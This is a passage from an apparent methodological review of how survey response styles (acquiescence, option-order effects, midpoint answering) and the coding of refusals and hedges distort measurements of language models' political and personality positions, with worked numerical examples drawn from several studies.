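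The questionnaire scores barely predicted behaviour, however. When 151 people rated samples of the models' writing on the same five qualities, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.09 with the questionnaire scores. The correlation was 0.40 for verbosity but −0.14 for guardedness, although the ratings of guardedness were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average on guardedness, while the raters put it almost two standard deviations above. Items borrowed from human psychology can't be the cause. More likely, what a model writes about itself has little to do with what it does. If so, a better questionnaire would not help much, and researchers would need to measure behaviour directly.

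*GYROval* avoids self-description by asking models to choose between two defensible courses of action in a concrete situation. Absolute scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the ranking of the 20 models stayed broadly the same across roles and topics. The ranking also held for the 11 models that were tested in Russian and at a second temperature. A stable ranking is enough to tell which of two models is more traditional. But if the average person's score fell within the range over which a model's score moved, the model could score below the average person in one version of the test and above them in another.

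A questionnaire calibrated only on models also has no human reference group. For example, there are no guardedness scores for Democrats to compare with a model's, and it would make little sense to ask voters how often they add disclaimers to their answers. People could answer GYROval's scenarios, which would put both groups on one scale again, but researchers would then have to test whether the scenarios work the same way for people and models.

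## Response styles that look like opinions

Even when a model interprets a survey item as people do, its answer may have little to do with the item's content. It may agree with any statement, or pick whichever option comes first. Survey researchers call these tendencies response styles. They cancel out on some questionnaires, but on others they produce a score that looks like a political opinion.

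### Ten statements and no stance

Suppose a survey has eight conservative statements, such as "Taxes are too high", and two liberal ones, such as "The government should do more for the poor". Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to +2 ("strongly agree"). Researchers flip the sign of the answers to the liberal statements, so that higher always means more conservative, and average all ten scores. Here the liberal statements are reverse-keyed and the conservative ones are forward-keyed.

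Suppose a survey has eight conservative statements and two liberal ones, and a respondent with no political views answers "agree" to all ten. Agreeing with a conservative statement counts as +1 and agreeing with a liberal one as −1, so the average score is (8 − 2)/10 = +0.6, which looks conservative. If the survey had five statements of each kind, the same answers would score 0. Agreeing regardless of what a statement says is called acquiescence. The table compares it with other response styles.

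| Respondent | Eight conservative, two liberal | Five of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "agree" | +0.6 | 0 |
| Always picks the first option, here "strongly agree" | +1.2 | 0 |
| Always picks the middle option | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the answer that sounds kinder, here the liberal one | −1 | −1 |
| Is mildly conservative but uses only the ends of the scale | +2 | +2 |

A preference for the first option looks the same as strong agreement, because the list begins with "strongly agree". If the list began with "strongly disagree", the same preference would score −1.2 on the unbalanced survey.

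A respondent who always chooses the middle option scores 0, but that score has meaning only in comparison with other people's. If several of the conservative statements are popular and the average person scores +0.5, this respondent is half a point to the left of the public. If the statements are unpopular and the average is −0.5, the same respondent is half a point to the right.

Extreme responding exaggerates any lean the items measure. The mild conservative in the last row would score +1 with answers of "agree" and "disagree", but using the ends of the scale doubles the score to +2. Extreme responding also doubles a false lean, so someone who strongly agrees with everything scores +1.2 on the unbalanced survey instead of +0.6.

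Socially desirable answering means choosing the answer that makes a better impression. Its effect on the score depends on which political side the better-sounding answers are on, regardless of how many statements are conservative. If the better-sounding answer is liberal on all ten items, a respondent who always chooses it scores −1 on both surveys. Adding items on which the conservative answer sounds better, perhaps about hard work or loyalty, would reduce the liberal shift.

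The CES items offer only "support" and "oppose", so a model can't favour middle or extreme answers, but it could still favour "support". Supporting an assault rifle ban is liberal and supporting easier concealed-carry permits is conservative, so the effects of this habit would partly cancel out. Researchers could measure what remains by adding an artificial respondent who supports all 46 proposals and seeing where it falls on the scale.

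### Separating agreement from opinion

Reverse-keyed items make it possible to estimate the habit itself. Meyer and colleagues use a simple model in which each answer depends on the respondent's position θ and a tendency to agree *b*, both measured from the middle of the scale. Before any signs are flipped, the average answers are

forward-keyed items: *F* = θ + *b*

reverse-keyed items: *R* = −θ + *b*.

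The position is therefore (*F* − *R*)/2 and the tendency to agree is (*F* + *R*)/2. If a share *r* of the items is reverse-keyed, the ordinary score equals

θ + (1 − 2*r*)*b*.

With two reverse-keyed items out of ten, *r* is 0.2 and the score is θ + 0.6*b*. When half the items are reverse-keyed, *b* cancels and the score is θ.

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues compared three models with more than a million people on 50 personality items. The models often agreed with opposite statements, for instance that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The study's measure of agreement, which is twice *b*, averaged close to zero in people and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on a five-point scale. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89 percent of the people. If the same tendencies carried over to the survey with eight conservative statements, they would move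 GPT-4 about 0.2 points to the right and the other two models about 0.45.

Meyer and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2026. They gave 300 personality items to 56 instruction-tuned models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Neuroticism, for example, has forward-keyed items such as "I worry about things" and reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool". People who agreed more with one kind of item tended to agree less with the other, and the correlation between their average answers to the two kinds ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the models, the correlation ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that agreed more than other models with one set of statements usually agreed more with their opposites too.

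The correlation also gives the share of variation due to response bias. If θ and *b* are unrelated, the covariance of *F* and *R* is the variance of *b* minus the variance of θ. Ignoring random error, that share is then (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this gives 84 percent in models (ρ = 0.68) and 9 percent in people (ρ = −0.82). Across all five traits, the share ranged from 81 to 90 percent in models and from 9 to 16 percent in people.

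Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Some models tended to agree with everything and others to disagree, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that the bias comes from a trained eagerness to please, which should make models lean toward agreement.

Bias can account for a share this large even if models are no more biased than people, because the share also depends on how much θ varies. Suppose *b* has a variance of 0.04 in both groups, while θ has a variance of 0.36 in people and only 0.01 in models. Bias then accounts for 10 percent of the variation among people and 80 percent among models. This explains part of the observed difference, since the models' estimated traits were bunched near the middle of the scale. But many models were also more biased in absolute terms. The ten commercial models came closest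 to people. Their typical bias matched the human median on two of the five traits and was about twice as large on two others.

These were personality items. Meyer and colleagues found similar problems on questionnaires and tasks about risk, but did not test political opinions. If the result carries over to them, it casts more doubt on rankings of models than on the comparison between models and voters. Tuned models have similar political positions, so small differences in response style could easily change their order, but moving all of them across the median voter would take a much larger bias in one direction.

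Response bias also makes a high Cronbach's alpha weak evidence of a real trait. If every item is keyed in the same direction, a respondent who agrees with everything answers as consistently as one with a strong trait. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, answers became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. On questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96.

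### An audit that missed the reversed items

Reverse-keyed items help only if researchers score them correctly. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether 37 models could stand in for survey respondents. They had the models answer a 68-item survey about work as the 263 Lithuanian employees who had completed it, described by traits such as age, education and position. The results therefore concern how models simulate described people, not the views they express without an assigned role.

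The audit gave each model a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on how closely its simulated employees matched the real ones. The data file stored the human answers to the 13 reverse-keyed items already reversed, but the original analysis did not reverse the models' answers. On "I usually resist new ideas", people's average answer was 1.86 on a five-point scale, which the file stored as 4.14. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, so a difference of 0.11 points looked like 2.17.

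The two researchers corrected the error in a second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*. Every model's score rose, but some rose more than others. gpt-5.4-mini's score rose from 0.714 to 0.743, but its rank fell from 1st of 37 to 10th of 36. The second ranking left out one model that had completed too few questionnaires. The main conclusion still held. The best language model in the first audit scored 0.81, about the same as a purely statistical model fitted to the answers of other employees.

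The original measure of acquiescence was also wrong. It subtracted the average answer to reverse-keyed items from the average answer to forward-keyed ones. That difference is zero for someone who agrees with everything and large for someone who responds to the content, so the measure counted responding to content as acquiescence. By this measure, gpt-5.4-mini agreed 1.29 human standard deviations more than people did. Averaging the two figures instead reduced the excess to 0.21.

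The models' preference for the middle of the scale made up most of what remained after the correction. Among 47 language models, the median model chose the ends of the scale for 3 percent of its answers, compared with 27 percent for people. It chose the midpoint for 38 percent, compared with 21 percent for people.

Flatter answers alone can move an average. On the two questionnaires with reverse-keyed items, people's answers to forward-keyed items averaged 2.00 points higher than their answers to reverse-keyed ones. The median model's difference was 1.20. The formula for θ halves these differences, which puts the employees 1.0 point on the favourable side of the middle and the median model 0.6. Flatter answers with the same lean would produce this gap, but a researcher could conclude that the models simulated less enthusiastic employees. Similarly, on a political survey where the public leans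 conservative, a model with flatter answers would appear to the left of the public.

The second audit also covered 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86 on "I usually resist new ideas", two points above the human average. It agreed slightly less than people did with forward-keyed statements and far more with reverse-keyed ones, so it seems to have processed the reversed wording incorrectly. Solar Decide Flash agreed much more than people did with both kinds. Both models look strongly acquiescent on the combined index, but only Solar Decide Flash tends to agree regardless of how a statement is keyed.

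### Order effects

The order of answer options also affects human respondents, though usually only modestly. Models are less predictable. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested nine models on five well-known survey effects. No model reproduced the human pattern on all five, and every model reacted to at least some question edits that do not affect people.

In more recent studies, the effect of reversing the answer options ranges from large to almost none. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), models answered as members of demographic groups, and reversing the options moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, toward the options listed later. That is 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than enough to change whether a model falls above or below a group's average. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing an agree–disagree scale changed the main measure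 only from 0.570 to 0.584.

The same model can favour different option positions in different question formats. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order effects, except in gpt-5-mini. That model leaned toward the option listed first by 16 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, but toward the one listed last by 23 points when it had to answer yes or no. Models also differ from one another, so no single correction can suit them all. On multiple-choice tests, *SCOPE* (2025) found that Llama models tended to choose the first option and Claude 3 Haiku the last, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the middle ones relatively often.

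A model's average can stay stable even when its individual answers change. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved the "unknown" option to each position on a test of social bias. Using one fixed order instead of all the orders changed the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, yet the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8 percent of the items. Such switches might have little effect on an average over hundreds of items, but they could distort a score for one issue with four items.

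A model may favor an answer because of its label rather than its position in the list. *GYROval* reports that Zheng and colleagues gave 1,000 questions to LLaMA-30B, with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters. The model chose A 35 percent of the time and D only 16 percent. Removing the letters made several models' choices much more even.

### Balancing, shuffling and forcing a choice

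Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items removes acquiescence from a simple average, but may not remove it from a scale that gives items different weights. Suppose principal component analysis gives five conservative statements a weight of 1 and five liberal ones a weight of 0.5. A respondent who agrees with everything then gets a weighted average of (5 − 2.5)/7.5 = +0.33. Researchers need to balance the weights, not just the number of items.

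Balanced items also depend on respondents understanding the reversed wording, which Microsoft-Decision-1 apparently did not. Meyer and colleagues checked whether their models had this problem by leaving out reverse-keyed items that contained a negation, and the correlations hardly changed. Misread negations therefore do not explain their result, but they could still affect a survey in another language or with different models.

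Social desirability is harder to remove. Someone who wants to seem calm will agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", just as a calm person would. In the equations above, this effect becomes part of θ. Likewise, a model that avoids harsh-sounding answers may support welfare and reject a statement blaming the poor, and no combination of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can show whether it favours the policy or the tone. Rewording the items neutrally would help more. If a model's position moves when only the tone changes, the scale is partly measuring tone.

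Shuffling the options corrects for preferences for a position or letter. With five unordered options, researchers can rotate the list so that each option appears once in each position, which takes five prompts instead of the 120 needed for every possible order. For an ordered scale, they can reverse the list half the time, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* did. Repeating a question in the same order does not help, because a fixed preference affects every repetition in the same way. According to *GYROval*, telling the model that the options are in random order does not remove the bias either.

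Reversing the options cannot replace balanced wording. A model that picks the first option switches from "agree" to "disagree" when the list is reversed, but a model that favors the word "agree" picks it in either order. Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the response scale on every item left their main pattern intact. They suggest reversing it on only half the items, but nobody has yet tested this as a remedy.

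Neither balancing nor shuffling distinguishes a respondent without opinions from a real moderate. Researchers can tell them apart by reporting the position along with *b* and how often the answer changes when the options are reordered.

In a forced-choice item, the respondent chooses between two statements, such as "Taxes are too high" and "Taxes are too low to pay for public services", instead of rating agreement with one. Without an "agree" option, acquiescence cannot affect the answer, and there is no midpoint or extreme to choose. But a model can still favor the statement that comes first or last. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gpt-5-mini leaned toward the last-listed option by 13 percentage points in a forced choice, so each pair needs to appear in both orders. Respondents can also still choose the nicer-sounding statement unless the two sound equally acceptable. The format cannot distinguish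 a slight preference from a strong one, and it makes a respondent with no preference choose anyway.

Response styles can still distort answers to two-option questions. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 12B leaned toward agreement when it had only two rating points, and that results were much more stable with four or more. Offering a choice between two opposed statements, instead of between "agree" and "disagree", avoids this lean toward agreement.

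Asking a model to answer without bias seems to achieve little. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried both such an instruction and examples of real employees' answers, and neither closed the gap between models and people.

### Rescaling by shared stimuli

Another approach is to accept that respondents use a scale differently and estimate the difference from how they rate the same things. In 1977, Aldrich and McKelvey proposed a method for surveys that ask people to place themselves, politicians and parties on a scale from liberal to conservative. Hare, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Using Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling to Study Citizens' Ideological Preferences and Perceptions*, developed a version that allows for missing answers and measures uncertainty. In both versions, respondent *i*'s placement of politician or party *j* is

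placement = α*ᵢ* + β*ᵢ*ζ*ⱼ* + error,

where ζ*ⱼ* is the true position, α*ᵢ* shifts all of the respondent's placements left or right, and β*ᵢ* stretches or compresses them. The respondent's own corrected position is

(self-placement − α*ᵢ*)/β*ᵢ*.

Suppose the true positions of the Democratic and Republican parties are −1 and +1, and three voters use a seven-point scale on which 7 is the most conservative.

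| Voter | Democrats | Republicans | Self | α | β | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

Voters A and B have the same politics but gave themselves different numbers. Voters A and C gave themselves the same number, but only C is as conservative as the Republican Party. In practice nobody knows the true positions, so the method estimates them from everyone's placements at once. Hare and colleagues kept only respondents who had placed at least three politicians or parties.

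They found that Americans often describe themselves and the candidates they like as moderate and exaggerate how extreme their opponents are. Raw self-placements therefore made the public look less polarized than it was. The correction becomes unreliable when β is close to zero, because dividing by a tiny number can put a respondent almost anywhere on the scale. A negative β means the respondent has reversed left and right.

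Anchoring vignettes apply the same idea to short descriptions, often of invented people or parties. Every respondent rates the same description, such as a party that wants lower taxes and fewer immigrants, and researchers compare each respondent's self-placement with their rating of the description. Invented parties have an advantage with language models, whose training data may include many published ratings of real parties.

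Researchers could ask a model to place itself and the two American parties on one scale and then apply the correction, but this would work only if the model used the scale the same way for itself as for others. A model may place the parties accurately, because it has read about them, and still call itself moderate because its training discourages it from taking sides. Its α and β would show no distortion, so the method would not correct the misleading self-placement. The correction also does not help with positions that researchers compute from policy items, such as those on the CES scale, because it estimates how respondents use the left–right scale, not how readily they agree with a proposal.

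It also requires everyone to be rating the same fact. A senator's political position is such a fact, and respondents can perceive it more or less accurately. But there is no shared true value for how admirable a senator is, and people's ratings may differ because their politics do. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, when they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages and then judge how favourable each description was. Some models generally gave higher ratings than others, and Teuken, a German model, tended to answer "very negative".

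Buyl and colleagues did not assume that all models used the rating scale in the same way, nor did they try to correct for this by subtracting each model's average from its individual ratings. Every model gave the top rating to Nicholas Winton, who helped hundreds of mostly Jewish children escape from Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. If one model's average rating were 0.1 higher than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, subtraction would turn their two ratings of 1.0 into 1.0 and 0.9 and create a disagreement that may not exist. For individual figures, they looked at the largest differences between groups of models and ignored the overall difference. They did subtract averages after combining the ratings of many figures with similar politics, where hitting the top of the scale matters less. These adjusted ratings show which kinds of politician a model favours relative to other models,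 but not whether it approves of politicians more than they do.

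## How refusals and hedges are coded

Language models often reply to political questions without giving an answer, which leaves nothing for response-style corrections to adjust. Researchers then have to decide how to code the reply, and their choice can move a model from one side of a group to the other.

### Kinds of non-answer

The table shows six replies to an item that asks about a ban on assault rifles and offers "support", "oppose" and "neither".

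| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't take positions on political questions." |
| Don't know | "I don't know enough about such a ban to say." |
| Neutral option | "Neither." |
| Balanced essay | A paragraph for the ban, a paragraph against it and no conclusion |
| Qualified stance | "Support, although a ban would do little about handguns." |
| Unreadable reply | A blank, or a text that breaks off before it names an option |

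Of these replies, only the qualified stance shows which side the respondent is on, leaving just its strength uncertain.

A neutral answer can mean several things, even when it comes from a person. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff et al., 2025) reviews research on why survey respondents choose the middle of a scale. Some hold a moderate view, while others are undecided, lack information, don't understand the item or would rather not reveal their opinion. One study it cites found that a middle option makes political items more valid when many people really are neutral, but less valid on polarizing topics.

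A model may also avoid answering because its developers trained it not to take sides. People who refuse usually have an opinion they want to keep private, but a model's refusal isn't evidence that it has one. Similarly, "I don't know enough" is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge if it can explain both sides of the gun debate in detail. Closed surveys have no real equivalent of a balanced essay, because people can only pick an option or skip the item.

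Blank replies are often technical failures. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write short texts about 107 policy proposals before that year's Swedish election. Of 148,302 replies, 1,952 were blank. DeepSeek produced 1,720 of them, almost all after reaching the length limit. The software had recorded the blanks as completed replies, and the researchers found them only in a later audit. Blanks made up 7 percent of DeepSeek's replies, compared with a refusal rate of 2.9 percent.

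A reply can also name an option without really answering the question. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B how concerned it was about AI systems using its personal data. It first chose "extremely concerned", but when asked to reconsider, it chose "not at all concerned", explaining that a machine has no personal data. The study's scale runs from caution to optimism about AI, so the model appeared to move from one end to the other, even though its second answer effectively meant that the question did not apply.

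### Ten items under each rule

Suppose a model gives four liberal answers (−1) and one conservative answer (+1) to ten items, and refuses the other five.

| What researchers do with the refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | (−4 + 1)/5 | −0.6 |
| Code them as the midpoint | (−4 + 1 + 0)/10 | −0.3 |
| Fill in the public's average on those items, here +0.2 | (−4 + 1 + 1)/10 | −0.2 |
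| Retry until the model answers, and get five liberal answers | (−9 + 1)/10 | −0.8 |
| Assume five conservative answers | (−4 + 6)/10 | +0.2 |
| Make refusal a separate category | (−4 + 1)/5, plus a refusal rate of 50 percent | −0.6 |

The model's first ten replies are the same under all five codings. If the average Democrat scores −0.5 on the ten items, the model is to the left of that average when researchers drop the refusals or retry, and to the right under the other three codings.

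If all five missing answers were liberal, the model's score would be −0.8, and if all five were conservative, it would be +0.2. Whatever the model would have answered, its score must be within this range. On a scale from −1 to +1, the width of the range is always twice the share of missing answers.

Hedges raise the same problem to a lesser degree. If one of the four liberal answers was "support, although …" and researchers count it as −0.5, the model's score without refusals changes from −0.6 to −0.5, the same as the average Democrat's.

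### Why dropping refusals can mislead

Researchers who drop the refusals and average the rest assume that the missing answers would have had the same average. This is reasonable if answers are missing completely at random, as they would be if a faulty form lost half of them. Under a weaker condition, called missing at random, refusals can depend on what the researchers have recorded, such as an item's topic, but not on what the missing answer would have been.

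A simple average can go wrong even under the weaker condition. Suppose the model refuses the five most contested of ten items and averages −0.6 on the rest. Democrats average −0.8 on the five it answers, because most of them agree about those, and −0.2 on the five it refuses, so their average over all ten is −0.5. The model looks more liberal than the average Democrat, but on the items it answered it is more conservative. Researchers can avoid this mistake by scoring people on the same five items.

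The two-parameter model makes this adjustment automatically, because it accounts for each item's cut point and discrimination. Its estimates will still be biased if refusals depend on the answer the language model would have given. For example, training might discourage harsh-sounding replies, so that a model refuses whenever its most likely answer is conservative and sounds harsh. The remaining answers will be mostly liberal and will place the model too far to the left, however carefully researchers have estimated the item parameters.

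The 20 abortion questions in Kour and colleagues' survey show how much a model's average score can depend on how refusals are coded. Answers are scored from −1 (strongly pro-choice) to +1 (strongly pro-life). The table gives the published averages, which leave out refusals, for four of the ten models. Multiplying each average by the share of usable answers gives roughly the average if refusals counted as zero.

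| Model | Usable answers | Average without refusals | Average with refusals as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9% | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 24% | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 37% | −0.89 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | −0.35 | −0.35 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the most pro-choice of the ten models by one calculation and the closest to neutral by the other. The three models that answered least often also have the most pro-choice averages. They may have answered only the questions on which a pro-choice answer was least controversial. In any case, a few answers from a model are weak evidence that it is more pro-choice than Llama, which answered every question.

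Refusals also depend on the topic and on who is asking. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave language models election-survey questions along with a short description of the user. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72 percent of the prompts about abortion but only 2.5 percent of those about the war in Ukraine. It refused 25.5 percent of prompts from users described as conservative and 16.2 percent from those described as liberal. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 percent and 3.1 percent for the same two groups.

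The researchers estimated the gap between a model's answers to liberal users and its answers to conservative users. Because refusals were more common for conservative users, they estimated it under several rules for coding refusals. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 5.5, in points on a five-point scale.

| Treatment of missing answers | Gap |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.615 |
| Keep only questions answered for both the liberal and the conservative version of a user | 0.579 |
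| Code them as neutral | 0.551 |
| Use only answers obtained by retrying | 0.472 |
| Assume the most unfavourable answers in either direction | −0.045 to 1.146 |

The gap is clearly positive under every rule except the last, which assumes an implausibly convenient pattern of missing answers. The gap is smaller among answers obtained by retrying than in the full set, which suggests that the refused prompts differed from the rest, as we would expect if answers were not missing at random. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap is still 0.769 under the most unfavourable assumptions, so the conclusion about that model does not depend on how refusals and hedges are coded.

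### The schemes in use

Santurkar and colleagues leave refusals out of OpinionQA's alignment score, so models that refuse at very different rates can get the same score. A model that puts 95 percent of its probability on refusing, 4 percent on "support" and 1 percent on "oppose" counts as 80 percent support, the same as a model that never refuses and splits 80 to 20.

When the last answer option is a hedge, its value is the mean of the other options' values. If the choices are "better", "worse" and "about the same", the values are 1, 2 and 1.5, so a model that always hedges is 0.5 away from every respondent who chose "better" or "worse".

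Aldahoul and colleagues count replies that take neither side as a separate class, "Other", in their robustness checks. This keeps unclear replies in the data, but a model that refuses an item twice counts as agreeing with itself, so high stability can mean either stable opinions or stable avoidance. Their issue scores leave out the models that refused too often, so those results apply only to models that answered often enough, and the others may have leaned differently.

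Macmillan-Scott and colleagues retried each prompt about a described user up to five times, allowing six attempts in total. If a model had a 72 percent chance of refusing on each attempt, it would refuse all six times on only 14 percent of prompts (0.72⁶). Retrying can therefore make a model that usually refuses appear to answer most prompts. The recorded answers come only from attempts in which the model answered, which may be rare in ordinary use.

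Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9 percent of these prompts at first, and about 12 percent still had no usable answer after the retries. If every prompt had a 17.9 percent chance of refusal on each attempt, only about one in 30,000 would have been refused on all six attempts. The model evidently refused some prompts almost every time and others almost never.

Retrying helped even less with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It refused only 5.4 percent of the prompts outright, but 41 percent still had no usable rating after six attempts. In most of those cases, the model gave a general overview of the issue instead of a rating. Raising the length limit from 15 tokens to 150 in a test made no difference, so the missing ratings were not due to lack of space. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues excluded the model from this part of the study.

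Other researchers score written text, where a balanced essay is a legitimate reply. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to write about 212 political issues in many formats, such as essays and blog posts. They sorted the texts into five levels of stance and a separate class for refusals. A text that presents only the favourable side is "only pro", and one that adds a brief caveat is "mostly pro". Neutral or ambivalent texts get the middle level, and two matching levels cover opposition.

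Whether researchers count hedged texts as stances strongly affects how many issues they find an opinion on. When the prompt took no side, at least half of GPT-4o mini's texts were "only pro" or "only con" on 36 issues. Adding the issues where most texts were "mostly" on one side brings the total to 111, about three times as many. The hedges are also the hardest to classify. The language model that sorted the texts scored 0.77 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure (F1), and 0.88 when Röttger and colleagues merged "only" with "mostly".

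The score used to compare the models with American voters is the share of responses in favour of an issue minus the share against. The voters all answered yes or no, but the models could also write neutral texts. A score of −0.5 among voters means that 75 percent are against and 25 percent in favour. A model could get the same score by arguing against the issue half the time and staying neutral the other half.

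Bruinsma and colleagues used the same classes but scored the five levels from +2 to −2 and left refusals out of the position. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 77 texts:

| Only pro | Mostly pro | Neutral | Mostly con | Only con | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 25 | 17 | 20 | 3 |

This gives (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74, or −0.46, which is −0.23 on a scale from −1 to +1. Subtracting the con share from the pro share gives (12 − 37)/77, or −0.32. The refusals make almost no difference here, but counting hedged objections as much as unhedged ones increases the apparent opposition by about 40 percent.

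Neutral texts also affect the comparison with Swedish parties, which could agree or disagree with a proposal, completely or in part, but could not be neutral, so their positions are −2, −1, +1 and +2. Like a survey respondent who always picks the midpoint, a model that always wrote neutral texts would be closest to whichever party gave the mildest answers. OpenAI's model was mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals, and its average distances from the eight parties were all between 1.52 and 1.78. These distances may be similar more because the model was so often neutral than because of anything about Swedish politics.

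Kour and colleagues code refusals in three ways in one study. Their survey offers a neutral option and a separate "refused" option. When they measure how stable the answers are, they place neutral at 0 and refusal at 0.5*i*, where *i* is the imaginary unit. This puts refusals on a second axis, half a unit from neutral and equally far from agreement and disagreement. When they measure how strong a model's opinions are, or how much two models differ, they count refusals as 0. They leave refusals out of their averages for each topic. Each choice has a rationale, but readers who compare the results need to know that refusals count differently in each.

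### Modelling avoidance and stance in two stages

Wachter and colleagues estimate avoidance separately instead of assigning it a number. Their 105 items cover economic and social issues in American politics. Six models each gave 105 free-text responses. Two were ordinary chat models, and the other four were versions the researchers had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

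The first stage is a logistic version of the two-parameter model, with avoidance in place of a yes:

Pr(avoid) = exp[*a*(θ − *b*)] / (1 + exp[*a*(θ − *b*)]).

Here θ is the model's tendency to avoid answering, *b* is the item's cut point and *a* is its discrimination.

In the formulas for both stages, the paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus. If *a* is 1 and θ is one unit above *b*, the correct formula gives 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. The printed one gives 2.72/(−1.72), or −1.58, which cannot be a probability. The researchers fitted their models with standard software, so the mistake is probably confined to the printed formulas.

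The second stage uses only the responses that express a stance. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", a similar curve gives the probability of the higher one. Each pair has its own cut point, so the step between two answers can be larger on one item than on another. This stage produces a second θ, which runs from left to right.

The table shows how often each model avoided taking a stance.

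| Version | ChatGPT 3.5 | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Trained to be liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained to be conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

On the left-right scale, the ordinary models fell between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are much less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed. The avoidance rates show that a test forcing ChatGPT 3.5 to choose would record many stances the model would not otherwise take. But the rates don't establish that its remaining answers are balanced, since it took a stance on only about eight items per run and all eight could lean the same way.

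The avoidance rate also covers more than refusals. The sorting has no middle category, so a balanced essay must count as either a stance or avoidance. In the Swedish study, OpenAI's newer model refused only 0.2 percent of the time but wrote mostly neutral texts. The two studies used different models and tasks, but similar caution could produce a very high avoidance rate in one and a very low refusal rate in the other.

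It is harder to establish whether avoidance can be separated from stance. The paper describes the first θ as a measure of ideological bias, although it is estimated from avoidance alone. With these six models, this θ mainly distinguishes the two ordinary versions from the four partisan ones. The partisan versions on both sides rarely avoid a question, while the ordinary ones, which are in the middle, avoid many. Avoidance and stance could therefore be closely related even if the correlation between them is near zero.

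A better test would include partisan models that often refuse and moderate ones that rarely do. The 630 runs are no substitute for these because they come from only six models. The second stage also drops every avoided item, so its left-right estimate still relies on answers being missing at random. A statistical model that estimated both traits together could let avoidance depend on stance, but it would need further assumptions about the unobserved answers.

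### Prompts that change the refusal rate

A model's refusal rate can change with its instructions. Kour and colleagues compared a direct question with a prompt that asked for reasoning first and another that asked the model to reconsider. The GPT models had the highest refusal rates under direct questions, but refused substantially less often under the other two prompts. Most of the other models also refused less often under those prompts.

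Counting refusals as 0 complicates the finding that reasoning can make models less neutral. GPT-4o's average strength of opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 with reasoning and was 0.62 after reflection. A model that answered 65 percent of the questions with an average strength of 0.7 would score 0.46. If it answered 90 percent just as strongly, it would score 0.63. Some or all of GPT-4o's increase could therefore have come from answering more questions.

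For Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely refused, the average fell from 0.79 to 0.69 with reasoning and to 0.66 after reflection. Its answers evidently became milder or more often neutral. A study that combined neutral answers and refusals into one "impartial" category could not distinguish a shift toward neutral answers from an increase in refusals.

The prompt can also blur the difference between "refused" and "don't know". Kour and colleagues included a sample question with the options "yes", "no", "unsure" and "no opinion", and labelled the choice of "no opinion" a refusal. In the reasoning version, the reason given for this choice was a lack of information. A model that followed the example would choose "refused" instead of "don't know" when it lacked information.

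How often a model gives a usable answer also depends on the type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings on only 48 percent of the ordinary survey items that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used. When they rewrote questions with politically loaded terms or assumptions, it gave usable ratings 97 percent of the time. It also wrote a usable text every time they asked for a short written response. Those prompts did not ask for the model's personal opinion, which probably helped.

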